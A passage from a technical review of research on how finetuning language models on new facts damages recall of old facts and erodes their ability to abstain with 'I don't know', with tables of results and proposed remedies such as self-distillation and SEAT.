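This probability can vary greatly between subjects, even if recognition works equally well in all of them. For example, a model might recognize half of the athletes and half of the scientists that users ask about, but know the sport of 95% of the recognized athletes and a paper by only 40% of the recognized scientists. Finetuning and calibration on athletes would show a 5% error rate among answers, while the same rule would give a 60% error rate for scientists. The answer rate would be 50% for both, so monitoring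 it would not reveal the difference.

Finetuning may also fail to use the signal that generalizes best. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) searched an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model for sparse autoencoder features that distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions. On SQuAD, where they selected the features, the best ones were about 80% accurate, and linear probes trained on all the activations were about 90% accurate. Outside SQuAD, both did well on equations with a missing variable. Some features also worked on questions about the ages of real and unknown celebrities, where the probe did badly, but the features did poorly on yes-or-no questions about a passage.

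In an earlier layer, neither the probe nor most of the top SQuAD features could separate the real celebrities from the unknown ones. Heindrich and colleagues found that the layer contained good features for this, but the search on SQuAD had selected different ones. Finetuning on a few subjects could likewise connect abstention to a signal that works only for those subjects, even when the model has a signal that works better for the rest.

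## How learning new facts damages answers about old ones

Teaching a model to abstain on what it doesn't know works only if the model can still use what it does know after finetuning. But finetuning data usually contain some facts that the model doesn't know, and learning them can make it give wrong answers to questions it used to get right. The damage extends to facts that the data never mention, and a few thousand examples can be enough to cause it.

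### Varying the share of unknown facts

Gekhman and colleagues measured this damage in PaLM 2-S, using their SliCK categories. All their finetuning sets had 6,142 questions about the same 12 kinds of fact, but the share of Unknown facts ranged from none to all. They trained every weight of the model for 50 epochs (passes through the data), by which point it reproduced every training answer. The test questions didn't overlap with the training data, so the model had to answer them from what it had learned in pretraining. Lower test accuracy meant it got more of those old facts wrong.

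The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Test accuracy usually peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when the model had fitted most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones, and then fell as it fitted the rest. Removing the unknown examples before training hardly changed the peak but prevented most of the later fall, so the unknown facts did little harm until the model learned them.

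A linear regression summarizes the pattern:

$$\text{accuracy} = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{kn}} \frac{N_{\text{kn}}}{N} + \beta_{\text{unk}} \frac{N_{\text{unk}}}{N}$$

$N_{\text{kn}}$ and $N_{\text{unk}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has fitted so far, and $N$ is 6,142.

| Test questions | $\beta_0$ | $\beta_{\text{kn}}$ | $\beta_{\text{unk}}$ | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
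| The 12 trained kinds of fact | 36.9 | +7.3 | −8.3 | 0.86 |
| The 7 held-out kinds of fact | 36.2 | +3.2 | −3.0 | 0.95 |

Fitting a dataset of only unknown facts lowers accuracy on the trained kinds of question by 8.3 percentage points. If half of the examples are unknown, fitting them all lowers it by about 4.2 points, which matches the fall from 43.0% to 38.8% that Gekhman and colleagues observed with such a dataset. Fitting the same examples lowers accuracy on the held-out kinds by 1.5 points. Learning where unfamiliar places are located thus makes the model worse at questions such as "Who founded [E]?", though the drop is only about a third as large as on the trained kinds.

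These averages understate how far accuracy on well-known facts can fall, because a third of the test questions are ones the model never knew. When all the training examples were unknown, accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions of the trained kinds fell from 95.6% at the early-stopping point to 55.8% after 50 epochs.

### Replacing unknown answers with "I don't know"

Gekhman and colleagues also took the dataset in which half the facts were unknown and replaced the answers to the unknown ones with "I don't know". The table shows their results on the kinds of fact used in training. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

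| Target for unknown facts | Training stopped | Answer rate | Accuracy on answered questions | Right answers, share of all questions | Error over all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Early | 100% | 43.0% | 43.0% | 57.0% |
| "I don't know" | Early | 58.7% | 61.8% | 36.3% | 22.4% |
| Correct answer | After 50 epochs | 100% | 38.8% | 38.8% | 61.2% |
| "I don't know" | After 50 epochs | 55.6% | 61.8% | 34.4% | 21.2% |

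Relabelling raised accuracy on answered questions from 43.0% to 61.8%, and longer training no longer reduced it. But relabelling also caused over-abstention. The early-stopped model declined 41% of the questions, although only 33% were Unknown, so it declined at least 8% of all questions even though the base model could sometimes answer them. Even so, 38% of the answers it gave were wrong.

Gekhman and colleagues could have tested whether the relabelled model's abstention carries over to new kinds of fact, because they already had seven held-out kinds. But they used those kinds only to study the damage from unknown facts and reported no abstention results for them. The regression shows that part of the damage spreads to new kinds of fact, but it doesn't show that abstention does too.

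### Three explanations for the damage

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, compare three explanations:

- **A habit of guessing.** Every training example rewards giving an answer, so the model learns to answer whether or not it has the knowledge. This is Schulman's argument. It predicts similar damage from any set of unknown facts.
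- **Limited capacity.** New facts take up space that old facts were using. The damage should then be widespread and depend on how much the model has to store.
- **Interference.** The model represents similar subjects in similar ways, so changing its answer about one also changes its answers about the others. Facts about subjects that resemble the new ones should suffer most.

They first reproduced the damage in a pretrained Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, using 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts. Accuracy on other HighlyKnown facts of the same four kinds peaked at 93%, then fell to 78% as the model learned the Unknown facts.

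To separate the explanations, one experiment assigned invented places to countries and taught a model the assignments. Some places had name-like labels made from pieces of real names, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The questions and countries were otherwise comparable, and the model learned all the new facts in both cases. After it learned a million facts about places with name-like labels, its accuracy on held-out real places had fallen by 39 percentage points. With random identifiers, the loss was between 0 and 4 points at every dataset size from a thousand to a million facts.

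This is strong evidence against capacity as the main cause. A million identifiers take at least as much space as a million plausible names, yet they displaced very little. At 2 bits per parameter, the model could hold 3 billion bits, and a million facts would use only 1% of that, even at a generous 30 bits each. Capacity could still matter for a nearly full model, a possibility that *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) raises for small models pretrained on large datasets.

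In a further experiment, Kaplan and colleagues varied the resemblance gradually by replacing one or two pieces of each name-like label with pieces of random identifiers. They then measured how similarly the base model represented the labels and real cities. They trained on 10,000 facts of each type.

| Labels of the new places | Average cosine similarity to real cities | Loss of accuracy on real places |
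|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Names with two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Names with one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Cosine similarity is 1 for representations that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The losses follow the same order as the similarities, which existed before finetuning.

### Bergadena and Milan

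Kaplan and colleagues explain this pattern with an associative memory, a simple mathematical model of how a network could store facts. Each subject $x$ has a list of numbers called a key, $k_x$, and each answer $y$ has an output direction, $u_y$. The memory $W$ is a sum over all stored facts, where $f(x)$ is the stored answer for subject $x$:

$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)} k_x^\top, \qquad s_y(x) = u_y^\top W k_x$$

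To answer a question about Milan, the model applies $W$ to Milan's key, computes a score $s_y$ for every country and picks the country with the highest score. It answers correctly as long as Italy's score is the highest.

Now suppose that finetuning teaches the model that Bergadena is in Greece. One training step changes the memory by

$$\Delta W = \eta \left(u_{\text{Greece}} - \bar{u}\right) k_{\text{Bergadena}}^\top$$

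where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar{u}$ is the average output direction, weighted by the probabilities that the model currently gives to each country. The step makes Greece a more likely answer for Bergadena. But Milan's questions use the same memory, so its score for Greece also changes, by

$$\eta \left\langle u_{\text{Greece}},\, u_{\text{Greece}} - \bar{u} \right\rangle \times \left\langle k_{\text{Bergadena}},\, k_{\text{Milan}} \right\rangle$$

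The last factor measures how much the two keys overlap. Suppose a step raises Greece's score relative to Italy's by 0.5 points for a key identical to Bergadena's, and Italy is 2 points ahead for Milan. With an overlap of 0.7, each step moves Milan 0.35 points towards Greece, so six steps on Bergadena or similar places make the model put Milan in Greece. With an overlap of 0.05, this takes more than 80 steps.

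In a real dataset, different new places belong to different countries, so many of these pushes cancel. What remains behaves like random noise that grows with the number of new facts. For an old fact $h$ and $M$ new facts, Kaplan and colleagues derive

$$P(\text{forget } h) \approx g\left(\frac{m_h}{\eta \sqrt{S_h / d}}\right), \qquad S_h = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \langle k_j, k_h \rangle^2$$

where $m_h$ is the lead of the right answer before finetuning, $d$ is the length of the keys and $g$ is a decreasing function. Four times as many new facts with the same overlap double the noise. Facts with a small lead should be easier to lose, and the experiments agree. The 1.5-billion-parameter model lost about 21 points on MaybeKnown facts and 13 on HighlyKnown ones, measured from before finetuning.

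But the formula doesn't fit all the results if we use the measured similarities as the overlaps. A million random identifiers with an average similarity of 0.45 give an $S_h$ of at least 200,000 on average. Ten thousand name-like places give at most 10,000, because a squared cosine can't exceed 1. The identifiers should therefore do more damage, but they do at most 4 points of damage, while the name-like places do 10.3. Kaplan and colleagues use the theory only to predict which condition does more damage, and it ranks the four types of label correctly. The overlap that matters must be much smaller than the raw similarity, perhaps because all keys share a large part that does little lasting harm.

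### Damage that reverses itself

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, give a reason why the common part might do less harm. They write each key as

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\, \mu + \sqrt{1 - \alpha}\, e_i$$

where $\mu$ is the same for all subjects, $e_i$ is specific to one subject and $\alpha$ sets the size of the common part. When the new answers all lie in one region of the output space, training pushes every old fact in the same direction through $\mu$. This can hide the old facts without erasing them, because the differences between them survive. Later in training, the network's normalization layers, which rescale its internal representations, reverse most of the shift. Changes through $e_i$ affect each fact differently and build up into permanent damage.

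A transformer (the type of network behind large language models) was trained on invented biographies and then finetuned on new people. Its recall of one group of old facts, which were not in the finetuning data, collapsed and partly returned, then went into a slow, lasting decline. When the new answers were spread over both regions of the output space, only the slow decline occurred.

This complicates Kaplan and colleagues' finding that the choice of answers in the new facts has little effect on the damage. When they replaced real countries with invented names or random labels as the answers, training on a million places with name-like names still lowered accuracy on old facts by 38 to 41 points. But they compared accuracy after training, so they would have missed a collapse that had already reversed. Palit and colleagues found that a pretrained language model recovered old facts only when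 the subjects of the new facts gave no clue to the answers. Subjects in ordinary finetuning data often give such clues, so developers can't count on recovery.

### Habit or interference?

Interference could explain at least part of the damage to held-out kinds of fact, which Gekhman and colleagues interpret as evidence for a habit of guessing. Some of the held-out questions were very similar to trained ones. For example, the trained question "Where was [E] founded?" and the held-out question "Who founded [E]?" are both about organisations and differ by only a few words. "Which country was [E] created in?" and "Who was [E] created by?" are similarly close.

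The random identifiers don't rule out a habit of guessing, either. A model could learn to guess when it sees a string such as "Loc_fcfb46ee" and behave normally when it sees a real name. In the experiments with invented places, Kaplan and colleagues tested only facts that the base model knew well, so they measured the loss of old knowledge. A habit of guessing should show most clearly on questions the model can't answer. They acknowledge that all three explanations can be true at once.

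In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) taught Qwen2.5-1.5B four attributes of invented people, such as their university and birth year. They then finetuned it on questions in which all the facts of one kind were new and all the others were known. Accuracy fell by more than half on that kind, and it also fell on the other kinds and on real questions from Wikidata. A few new facts did more damage when they were the only examples of their kind than when they were mixed with known examples of the same kind.

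In a separate experiment, Dang and colleagues trained the model on new facts in reasoning questions, then tested it on rewritten versions of those questions.

| Wording of the test questions | Meaning | Tokens shared with the trained questions | Drop in performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 100% | 25.6% |
| Similar | Same | 97% | 18.8% |
| Similar | Different | 89% | 16.6% |
| Different | Same | 62% | 6.7% |
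| Different | Different | 52% | 5.9% |

The damage depended much more on the wording of the questions than on their meaning. This fits interference if a key represents the whole question and not just the name in it. Kaplan and colleagues couldn't have seen this effect because they kept the question template fixed. The 5.9% drop in the last row could come from a general habit of guessing, but it could also come from interference because the questions still shared half of their tokens.

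For untouched subjects, the explanations predict different failures:

| Explanation | Untouched subjects that resemble the new facts | Untouched subjects that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Habit of guessing | More guesses on unfamiliar questions | More guesses on unfamiliar questions |
| Limited capacity | Loss of known facts | Similar loss of known facts |
| Interference | Loss of known facts | Little change |

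Interference probably causes most of the measured loss of known facts. It may not explain why a model that has lost a fact guesses instead of abstaining, and the experiments of Kang and colleagues support the view that this guessing is a learned response. Both effects can occur in the same model. After finetuning on data about companies, a model might forget who founded some of them and guess when asked. It might also start guessing about obscure rivers, even though its knowledge of rivers is intact.

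Forgetting also makes the labels that separate known from unknown facts outdated. Suppose a system answers exactly the questions its base model always got right. After the ordinary finetuning in Kaplan and colleagues' main experiment, 22% of its answers about held-out facts of the same kinds as the training facts would be wrong.

### Overconfidence before any finetuning

The tendency to guess can begin before finetuning. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer with 44 million parameters on invented biographies and regularly tested it on people who were not in the training data. A model that knows nothing about a person should give each possible answer a probability equal to its overall frequency, which would be 1% each for 100 equally common universities.

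Early in training, the model did roughly this. But as soon as it began to learn facts about individual people, it also began to make confident, wrong predictions about people it had not seen in training. It was still less confident about them than about people it had seen, so its probabilities contained some information useful for deciding when to abstain.

Zucchet and colleagues then finetuned the model on new people. Its performance on the old ones collapsed within about a hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in old biographies reduced the final loss but didn't prevent the initial collapse. When they instead finetuned on people who had rarely appeared in pretraining, there was no collapse, and accuracy on them rose from about 50% to nearly 70%.

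Zucchet and colleagues' model lost its old facts early in training, whereas the damage to PaLM 2-S came late. The experiments differ in many ways, including model size, and most of Gekhman and colleagues' datasets contained known facts that could have protected PaLM 2-S. Stopping early would have been the wrong remedy for Zucchet and colleagues' model, because the loss came before the model had learned much.

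The studies also differ on which parts of the model cause the damage. Zucchet and colleagues found that attention patterns barely changed during finetuning, and they reproduced the collapse in a small network without any attention, which suggests that the MLP sublayers are responsible. Kaplan and colleagues found that training only those sublayers did as much damage as training the whole model. But Dang and colleagues found that as the model learned new facts, its attention to the name in the question fell. When they added a penalty for changes in the attention layers' outputs, accuracy on Wikidata questions improved even though attention to the names fell further, so loss of attention to names can't be the whole explanation.

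### Remedies during training

The simplest remedies are to stop early or to filter out unknown facts. When half the facts in Gekhman and colleagues' dataset were unknown, stopping at peak accuracy preserved 4.2 points. When all of them were unknown, it preserved 11.7 points, but accuracy was still just 37.5%. Filtering too strictly can lower accuracy. A model finetuned only on HighlyKnown facts got 60.1% of MaybeKnown test questions right, while one finetuned on MaybeKnown facts got 69.9%, with almost no loss on the HighlyKnown ones.

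Kaplan and colleagues tested several ways to train on a mixture of known and unknown facts. In the table, "old facts" are the held-out HighlyKnown facts.

| Method | New facts learned | Old facts answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary finetuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Unknown facts filtered out | None included | 95.8% |
| Only attention weights updated | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| LoRA, best setting | 94.8% | 83.4% |
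| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

Updating only the attention weights protects old facts because the model learns the question format but almost none of the new facts. In models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, Kaplan and colleagues had to restrict training further, to a single type of attention matrix.

Self-distillation allows the model to learn the new facts and still keep most of the old ones. It works as follows:

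1. Finetune the model on known facts for one epoch, so that it learns the format, and save a copy.
2. Continue training on known and unknown facts together.
3. At each step, add a penalty for moving away from the saved copy's output probabilities:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{distill}}$$

The penalty $L_{\text{distill}}$ measures the difference between the two sets of probabilities and is multiplied by $\lambda$, here 1. Self-distillation reduced the loss of old facts from about 15 points to 2. Penalizing changes in the weights was much less effective, which the associative memory can explain. A weight penalty treats all changes of the same size alike, but a change does the most damage when it raises the score of a competing answer. Applying $L_{\text{distill}}$ to only the 76 tokens that the saved copy considered most likely worked about as well as applying it to the whole vocabulary,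 while applying it to 76 random tokens gave no benefit.

The method also worked on 15,000 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. Accuracy on old facts ended 1.7 points below the best level seen in any run, compared with 7.4 points below for ordinary finetuning. That test used only 229 facts, so the exact figures are uncertain.

Dang and colleagues' remedy, KnownPatch, changes the order of the data instead. They trained the model on unknown facts first and added known facts at the end. When the known facts made up 20% of the data, accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. The same mixture in random order did worse. KnownPatch also helped with kinds of fact that the added examples didn't include, which is useful if the finetuning data cover only a few subjects.

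None of these remedies teaches a model to abstain. Filtering removes the examples that could be labeled "I don't know", and self-distillation preserves the saved copy's behavior, including its guesses.

### Rewriting the training responses

Filtering whole examples is wasteful for long responses, which may contain one unknown claim among many known ones. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, compare methods that adapt each response to what the base model knows. They introduce two of their own. Evidence Rewrite starts from a response written by the base model, checks its claims against Wikipedia and keeps the supported ones. Recall Rewrite starts from the original human response:

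1. A stronger model splits the response into separate claims and writes five questions about each claim that requires knowledge.
2. The base model answers each question twice.
3. A claim counts as known if at least two of the questions get an answer that supports it and no more than two get an answer that contradicts it.
4. The stronger model removes the unknown claims and rewrites the response. If too little remains, it writes an abstention instead.

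Becker and colleagues applied these methods to 3,468 conversations and finetuned Qwen 3 4B, which had only been pretrained. They then asked for biographies of 500 people with Wikipedia pages.

| Training responses | Biographies declined | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |

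Recall Rewrite made the biographies more accurate, but the model declined half of the requests and gave half as many supported claims. The paper's main score, which counts every abstention as fully correct, rose from 34.1 to 76.4. Among the biographies the models wrote, the average share of supported claims rose from about 34% to 52%.

Recall Rewrite also increased abstention on questions the model should perhaps have answered. On RefuNQ, the share of unanswerable questions the model declined rose from 51% to 79%. Judging from the published precision figures, the share of answerable questions it declined also rose, from 24% to 47%. The model may not have known the answers to some of these, so the increase may not all be over-abstention.

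In another experiment, Becker and colleagues tested whether the unknown claims themselves made the difference. They built three training sets that differed only in which claims the answers kept. Each set had the same prompts, with 1,777 answers and 302 abstentions.

| Known claims among those requiring knowledge | Biographies declined, out of 500 | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
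| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

Each model was trained on 302 abstention examples, but the models whose other training answers stated facts they didn't know almost never abstained. Those answers were also somewhat shorter, which may have contributed. Still, the result fits Kang and colleagues' account of a shared fallback.

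## How finetuning erases abstention the model already had

Finetuning can make a model answer questions it used to decline, even when the model forgets no facts. A test of accuracy on familiar facts would detect forgetting but miss this change. The risk is greatest for instruction-tuned models, because many of them have already learned to abstain.

### Abstention after learning a few hundred facts

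In *SEAT*, first presented as *Don't Make It Up*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) measured this loss in instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They taught each model one of three sets of new facts. PISTOL has 400 questions and answers about 20 invented contracts, TOFU has 4,000 about 200 invented authors, and the third set covers news from the first half of 2025, after the models' training data ends.

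They then asked the finetuned models 187 questions about things that don't exist, such as the rules of an imaginary sport called "ftszeqohwq". Both models had declined such questions before finetuning. Twenty people judged the responses, and a response passed as an abstention only if it clearly expressed a lack of knowledge and referred to the content of the question. The table shows the share of responses that passed.

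| Finetuning method | Llama, PISTOL | Llama, TOFU | Llama, news | Qwen, PISTOL | Qwen, TOFU | Qwen, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full finetuning | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LoRA | 0.0% | 12.7% | 0.0% | 4.7% | 15.2% | 5.8% |
| R-Tuning | 0.5% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 5.2% | 18.9% | 6.8% |
| Replay | 80.6% | 48.7% | 65.4% | 63.9% | 73.3% | 78.0% |
| SEAT | 95.4% | 97.7% | 97.7% | 100.0% | 99.4% | 100.0% |

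Every method taught the new facts almost perfectly. Replay mixes the new data with abstention examples about other unfamiliar questions, while Shen and colleagues' method, SEAT, needs none.

One test question asked whose death Kevin Farrell announced on April 21, 2025 (Pope Francis's). The original Llama model replied that it wasn't aware of any such announcement and asked for more context. After full finetuning on PISTOL, which contains only data about contracts, it replied "The death of a 14-year-old boy."

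If each fact takes 30 bits and each parameter stores 2, 400 facts take up less than a millionth of an 8-billion-parameter model's capacity. Finetuning on them still removed abstention on subjects the data never mentioned. The shared fallback that Kang and colleagues propose would explain this, because every PISTOL example pairs an unfamiliar question with a definite answer.

R-Tuning's low scores may be partly due to how it was tested. With R-Tuning, the model normally states how sure it is after answering, but the published reply to the Farrell question is just "Abraham Accords", so the judges may have seen only the guesses and not the statements of uncertainty. The base model also knew none of the PISTOL facts. If the R-Tuning labels came from PISTOL alone, nearly all of them would have been "unsure", and the model would have had almost no "sure" examples to compare them with.

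### Displaced activations

Shen and colleagues suggest that finetuning shifts the model's activations on unfamiliar questions away from the region that leads to abstention. In plots of the original Llama model's final layer, questions about well-known facts were clearly separate from questions about invented contracts and authors. After full finetuning on PISTOL, the questions about invented authors overlapped with those about well-known facts.

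They also derive an inequality. Let $h_\theta(Q)$ be the final activations for question $Q$ in a model with weights $\theta$, and let $W_U$ be the matrix that turns these activations into a score for each possible next token. A function $S$ converts the token scores into a tendency to abstain between 0 and 1, and $A(\theta)$ is its average over questions on which the model should abstain. If a change of size $\delta$ in the token scores changes $S$ by at most $L\delta$, then

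$$|A(\theta) - A(\theta_0)| \leq L \, \lVert W_U \rVert \; E\left[\lVert h_\theta(Q) - h_{\theta_0}(Q) \rVert\right]$$

where $\theta_0$ is the original model and $\lVert W_U \rVert$ is the most that $W_U$ can stretch any change in the activations. To prove it, suppose the activations for a question move by $m$. The token scores then change by at most $\lVert W_U \rVert m$, so $S$ changes by at most $L \lVert W_U \rVert m$, and averaging over questions gives the result.

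Abstention can therefore fall a lot only if the activations on unfamiliar questions move a lot. The converse doesn't hold, because activations can move in directions that don't affect abstention. The derivation assumes $W_U$ is fixed. If finetuning changes $W_U$, abstention can fall even if the activations don't move.

The inequality doesn't bound the error on a new subject, because the average on the right depends on which questions are included. Suppose that $L \lVert W_U \rVert$ is 0.1 and that activations move by 0.2 on unfamiliar questions about authors. Abstention on those questions can then fall by at most 2 percentage points. If activations move by 12 on unfamiliar questions about medicines, the bound is 1.2, which allows abstention to fall by any amount. The small movement for authors doesn't limit the movement for medicines, so a developer has to measure the movement for medicines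 too.

That measurement only compares the two models' activations on the same questions, so it doesn't need correct answers, but the developer has to know which questions are unfamiliar. A small change in activations shows only that the finetuned model abstains about as often as the original. If the original model guessed on half of the unfamiliar questions about medicines, the finetuned model will still guess on about half.

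### Sparse updates and swapped names

SEAT tries to limit the movement in two ways:

1. Choose 20% of the model's weights at random and train only those. The rest stay frozen.
2. Copy each training question and replace the name of its subject with a random invented one. Penalize the model if its output probabilities on the copy differ from the original model's.

The total loss is

$$L_{\text{SEAT}} = L_{\text{task}} + \gamma \, \text{KL}\left(p_{\text{original}} \,\Vert\, p_{\text{finetuned}}\right)$$

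where KL measures the difference between the two sets of probabilities on the copies, and $\gamma$ is 1.

For example, a training question asks for the address of Wnzatj SAS, a company in one of the invented contracts. The copy asks the same about a company that appears in no contract. The original model would decline to answer the copy, so SEAT's penalty pushes the finetuned model to decline too. In effect, the original model supplies an abstention example for every new fact. Self-distillation uses a similar penalty to protect old facts, while SEAT applies it to questions the model can't answer. Both methods would preserve any guessing by the original model.

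With Llama on PISTOL, the name penalty alone gave 63.0% appropriate abstention, sparse updates alone gave 80.6%, and both together gave 95.4%. Freezing the weights that matter most for abstention, instead of random ones, raised the rate for sparse updates alone to 90.5%, but Shen and colleagues chose those weights using the 187 test questions.

The SEAT paper also proves that, at the same learning rate, the upper limit on how far activations can move in one step is no higher for sparse updates than for full updates. But its experiments used learning rates two to three times higher for SEAT than for full finetuning, so the proof doesn't cover the comparison in the table. The measurements are more convincing. As more weights were frozen, activations moved less on unseen questions, and abstention was highest with 80% frozen.

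Words such as "imaginary" and "mythical" make many of the 187 questions easy to recognize. In a harder test, Shen and colleagues finetuned models on the contracts and asked them about the invented authors, and did the reverse. With SEAT, the models abstained appropriately on 91% to 96% of these questions. This is good evidence that abstention survives on a subject the finetuning didn't cover, though both subjects consist of invented entities.

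The check for over-abstention is weaker. SEAT models correctly answered an average of 99.1% of questions about famous facts, such as "Who wrote Romeo and Juliet?" A model could pass this test and still decline half the questions it could answer about minor novelists. But Llama's accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 51.0% to 57.6% after SEAT training on PISTOL, so it probably didn't start declining many of the trivia questions it could already answer. A stricter check would measure how often the finetuned model answers questions that the original model gets right only some of the time.

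*DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark for models that can consult documents, shows how many correct answers a model can lose with other methods. A 7-billion-parameter model finetuned to abstain when the documents lack the answer got 24.5% of answerable questions right, compared with 57.9% for its baseline, although the two were about equally accurate on the questions they attempted.

### A distinction the model no longer uses

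Other evidence suggests that finetuned models can still tell which questions they should decline. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, finetuned an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA, which made it abstain much less. They had trained linear probes on the original model's activations to separate answerable questions from questions with false premises, and these probes still worked on the finetuned model without retraining. Abstention recovered substantially after only 60 steps of training on abstention data.

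The probe results seem to conflict with the overlapping groups in the plots of Shen and colleagues, but both findings could be right. A probe can use every direction in the activations, including those the plots leave out. The probes' score also measures only ranking, which would stay the same if finetuning moved the activations for every question equally far towards answering. The probe results may also be weak evidence about missing knowledge, since a false premise can be visible in a question's wording.

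Shi and colleagues use their finding to repair models. They reset the neurons that matter for abstention but not for the new task to their original values, then make small corrections so that the restored neurons fit with the rest of the model. On RefuNQ, the gap between the shares of unanswerable and answerable questions that the model declined grew from 17 to 38 percentage points, while accuracy on HotpotQA barely changed (30.65% to 30.30%). But on the false-premise questions, the gap shrank from 23 to 18 points, even though F1, the paper's main score, rose from 57 to 68. A model that declines every question gets an F1 of 67 if half the questions are unanswerable, so some of the apparent recovery comes from the model declining more questions overall.

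### Training models to reason

Many recent models have been further trained to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested how this training affects abstention. The benchmark has more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets, covering six reasons to abstain: unknown answers, false premises, outdated information, subjective questions, missing context and unclear intent. The study tested 20 models and used Llama 3.1 8B to judge whether each response was an abstention. The judge was 88% accurate on a human-labelled sample.

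Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the instruction-tuned models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average when they should have. They did worse even on ordinary mathematics and science problems with necessary information removed. When s1.1 could reason for longer, it solved more problems, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

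*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that the 24% figure comes from only these two pairs. Both reasoning models also learned from worked examples by stronger models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The Tülu 3 models show this effect more clearly because their developers released a version after each training stage. Supervised finetuning and training on human preferences mostly increased abstention, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers then reduced it.

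A later study, *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth et al., 2026), supports the general finding with more models. It compared six reasoning models with instruction-tuned counterparts. The instruction-tuned models were better at abstaining on unanswerable questions than at answering the others correctly, while the reasoning models were worse at abstaining. On unanswerable questions, the reasoning models usually identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning but continued anyway.

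Reasoning doesn't always make a model worse at judging its own answers. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that the confidence reasoning models state matches their accuracy better than it does for other models. Kirichenko and colleagues found that models expressed uncertainty many times in their reasoning, then gave a definite final answer. Asking a model to reason step by step, with no extra training, lowered the accuracy of existing abstention methods by only 2.6% on average in *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026). These results suggest that the main problem is how models learn to turn their reasoning into a final answer.

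### What the reward pays for

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) used reinforcement learning to train four models on about 40,000 solvable mathematics problems. A right answer earned 1 point, and any other response, including "I don't know", earned 0. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% of unanswerable word problems before this training and 8% afterwards. The other three models declined 1% or less after training.

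They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, on which only "I don't know" earned the point.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, solvable problems only | With 10% unanswerable | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, solvable problems only | With 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable word problems declined | 8% | 85% | 0% | 79% |
| Unanswerable SelfAware questions declined | 9% | 99% | 1% | 70% |
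| Accuracy on solvable school problems (GSM8K) | 90% | 85% | 83% | 79% |

SelfAware isn't about mathematics, so Song and colleagues conclude that the models learned to recognize the limits of their knowledge. But all five of their tests with answerable questions were mathematical, and a model that declined every question outside mathematics would score 100% on SelfAware. The Qwen model declined more often on SelfAware than on the word problems, which resemble its training data, so it may also decline ordinary factual questions that it could answer.

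The size of the reward for abstaining can determine whether a model mostly answers or mostly abstains. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model that solved 70.1% of grade-school problems when it answered. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0, the predicted tipping point is a reward of about 0.70 for abstaining. Every run ended with the model answering at least 60% of the problems when the payoffs favoured answering strongly enough, and at most 20% when they favoured abstaining strongly enough. Too large a reward for abstaining can therefore make a model decline most problems, even though it could solve most of them.

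Tsvilodub and colleagues changed the reward in another way, by penalizing reasoning that continues after the model has decided whether information is missing. This improved abstention by 14.7% on average and shortened the reasoning by 44%. A model can therefore be trained to reason without losing as much abstention, but the training and test questions came from the same two benchmarks, so the result doesn't show whether the improvement carries over to new subjects.

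### Recalibrating after finetuning

A confidence threshold set before finetuning has no guarantee afterwards. In *Continual Calibration*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) tested this for prediction sets by finetuning five models on sequences of classification and multiple-choice tasks. They kept the original thresholds, which were set for 90% conformal coverage. On average, coverage fell by 20.6 percentage points and accuracy by 5.4. Llama 3 8B lost 31 points of coverage on one sequence but only 3 points of accuracy, so stable accuracy does not justify keeping an old threshold.

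They then compared ways to set a new one. These are the results for Llama 3 8B on a sequence that mixed several kinds of task.

| Threshold after finetuning | Loss of conformal coverage |
|---|---|
| Original threshold | 33.1 points |
| New threshold from the latest task only | 12.8 points |
| New threshold from all tasks together | 5.6 points |
| Separate threshold for each task, 200 examples each | 1.8 points |

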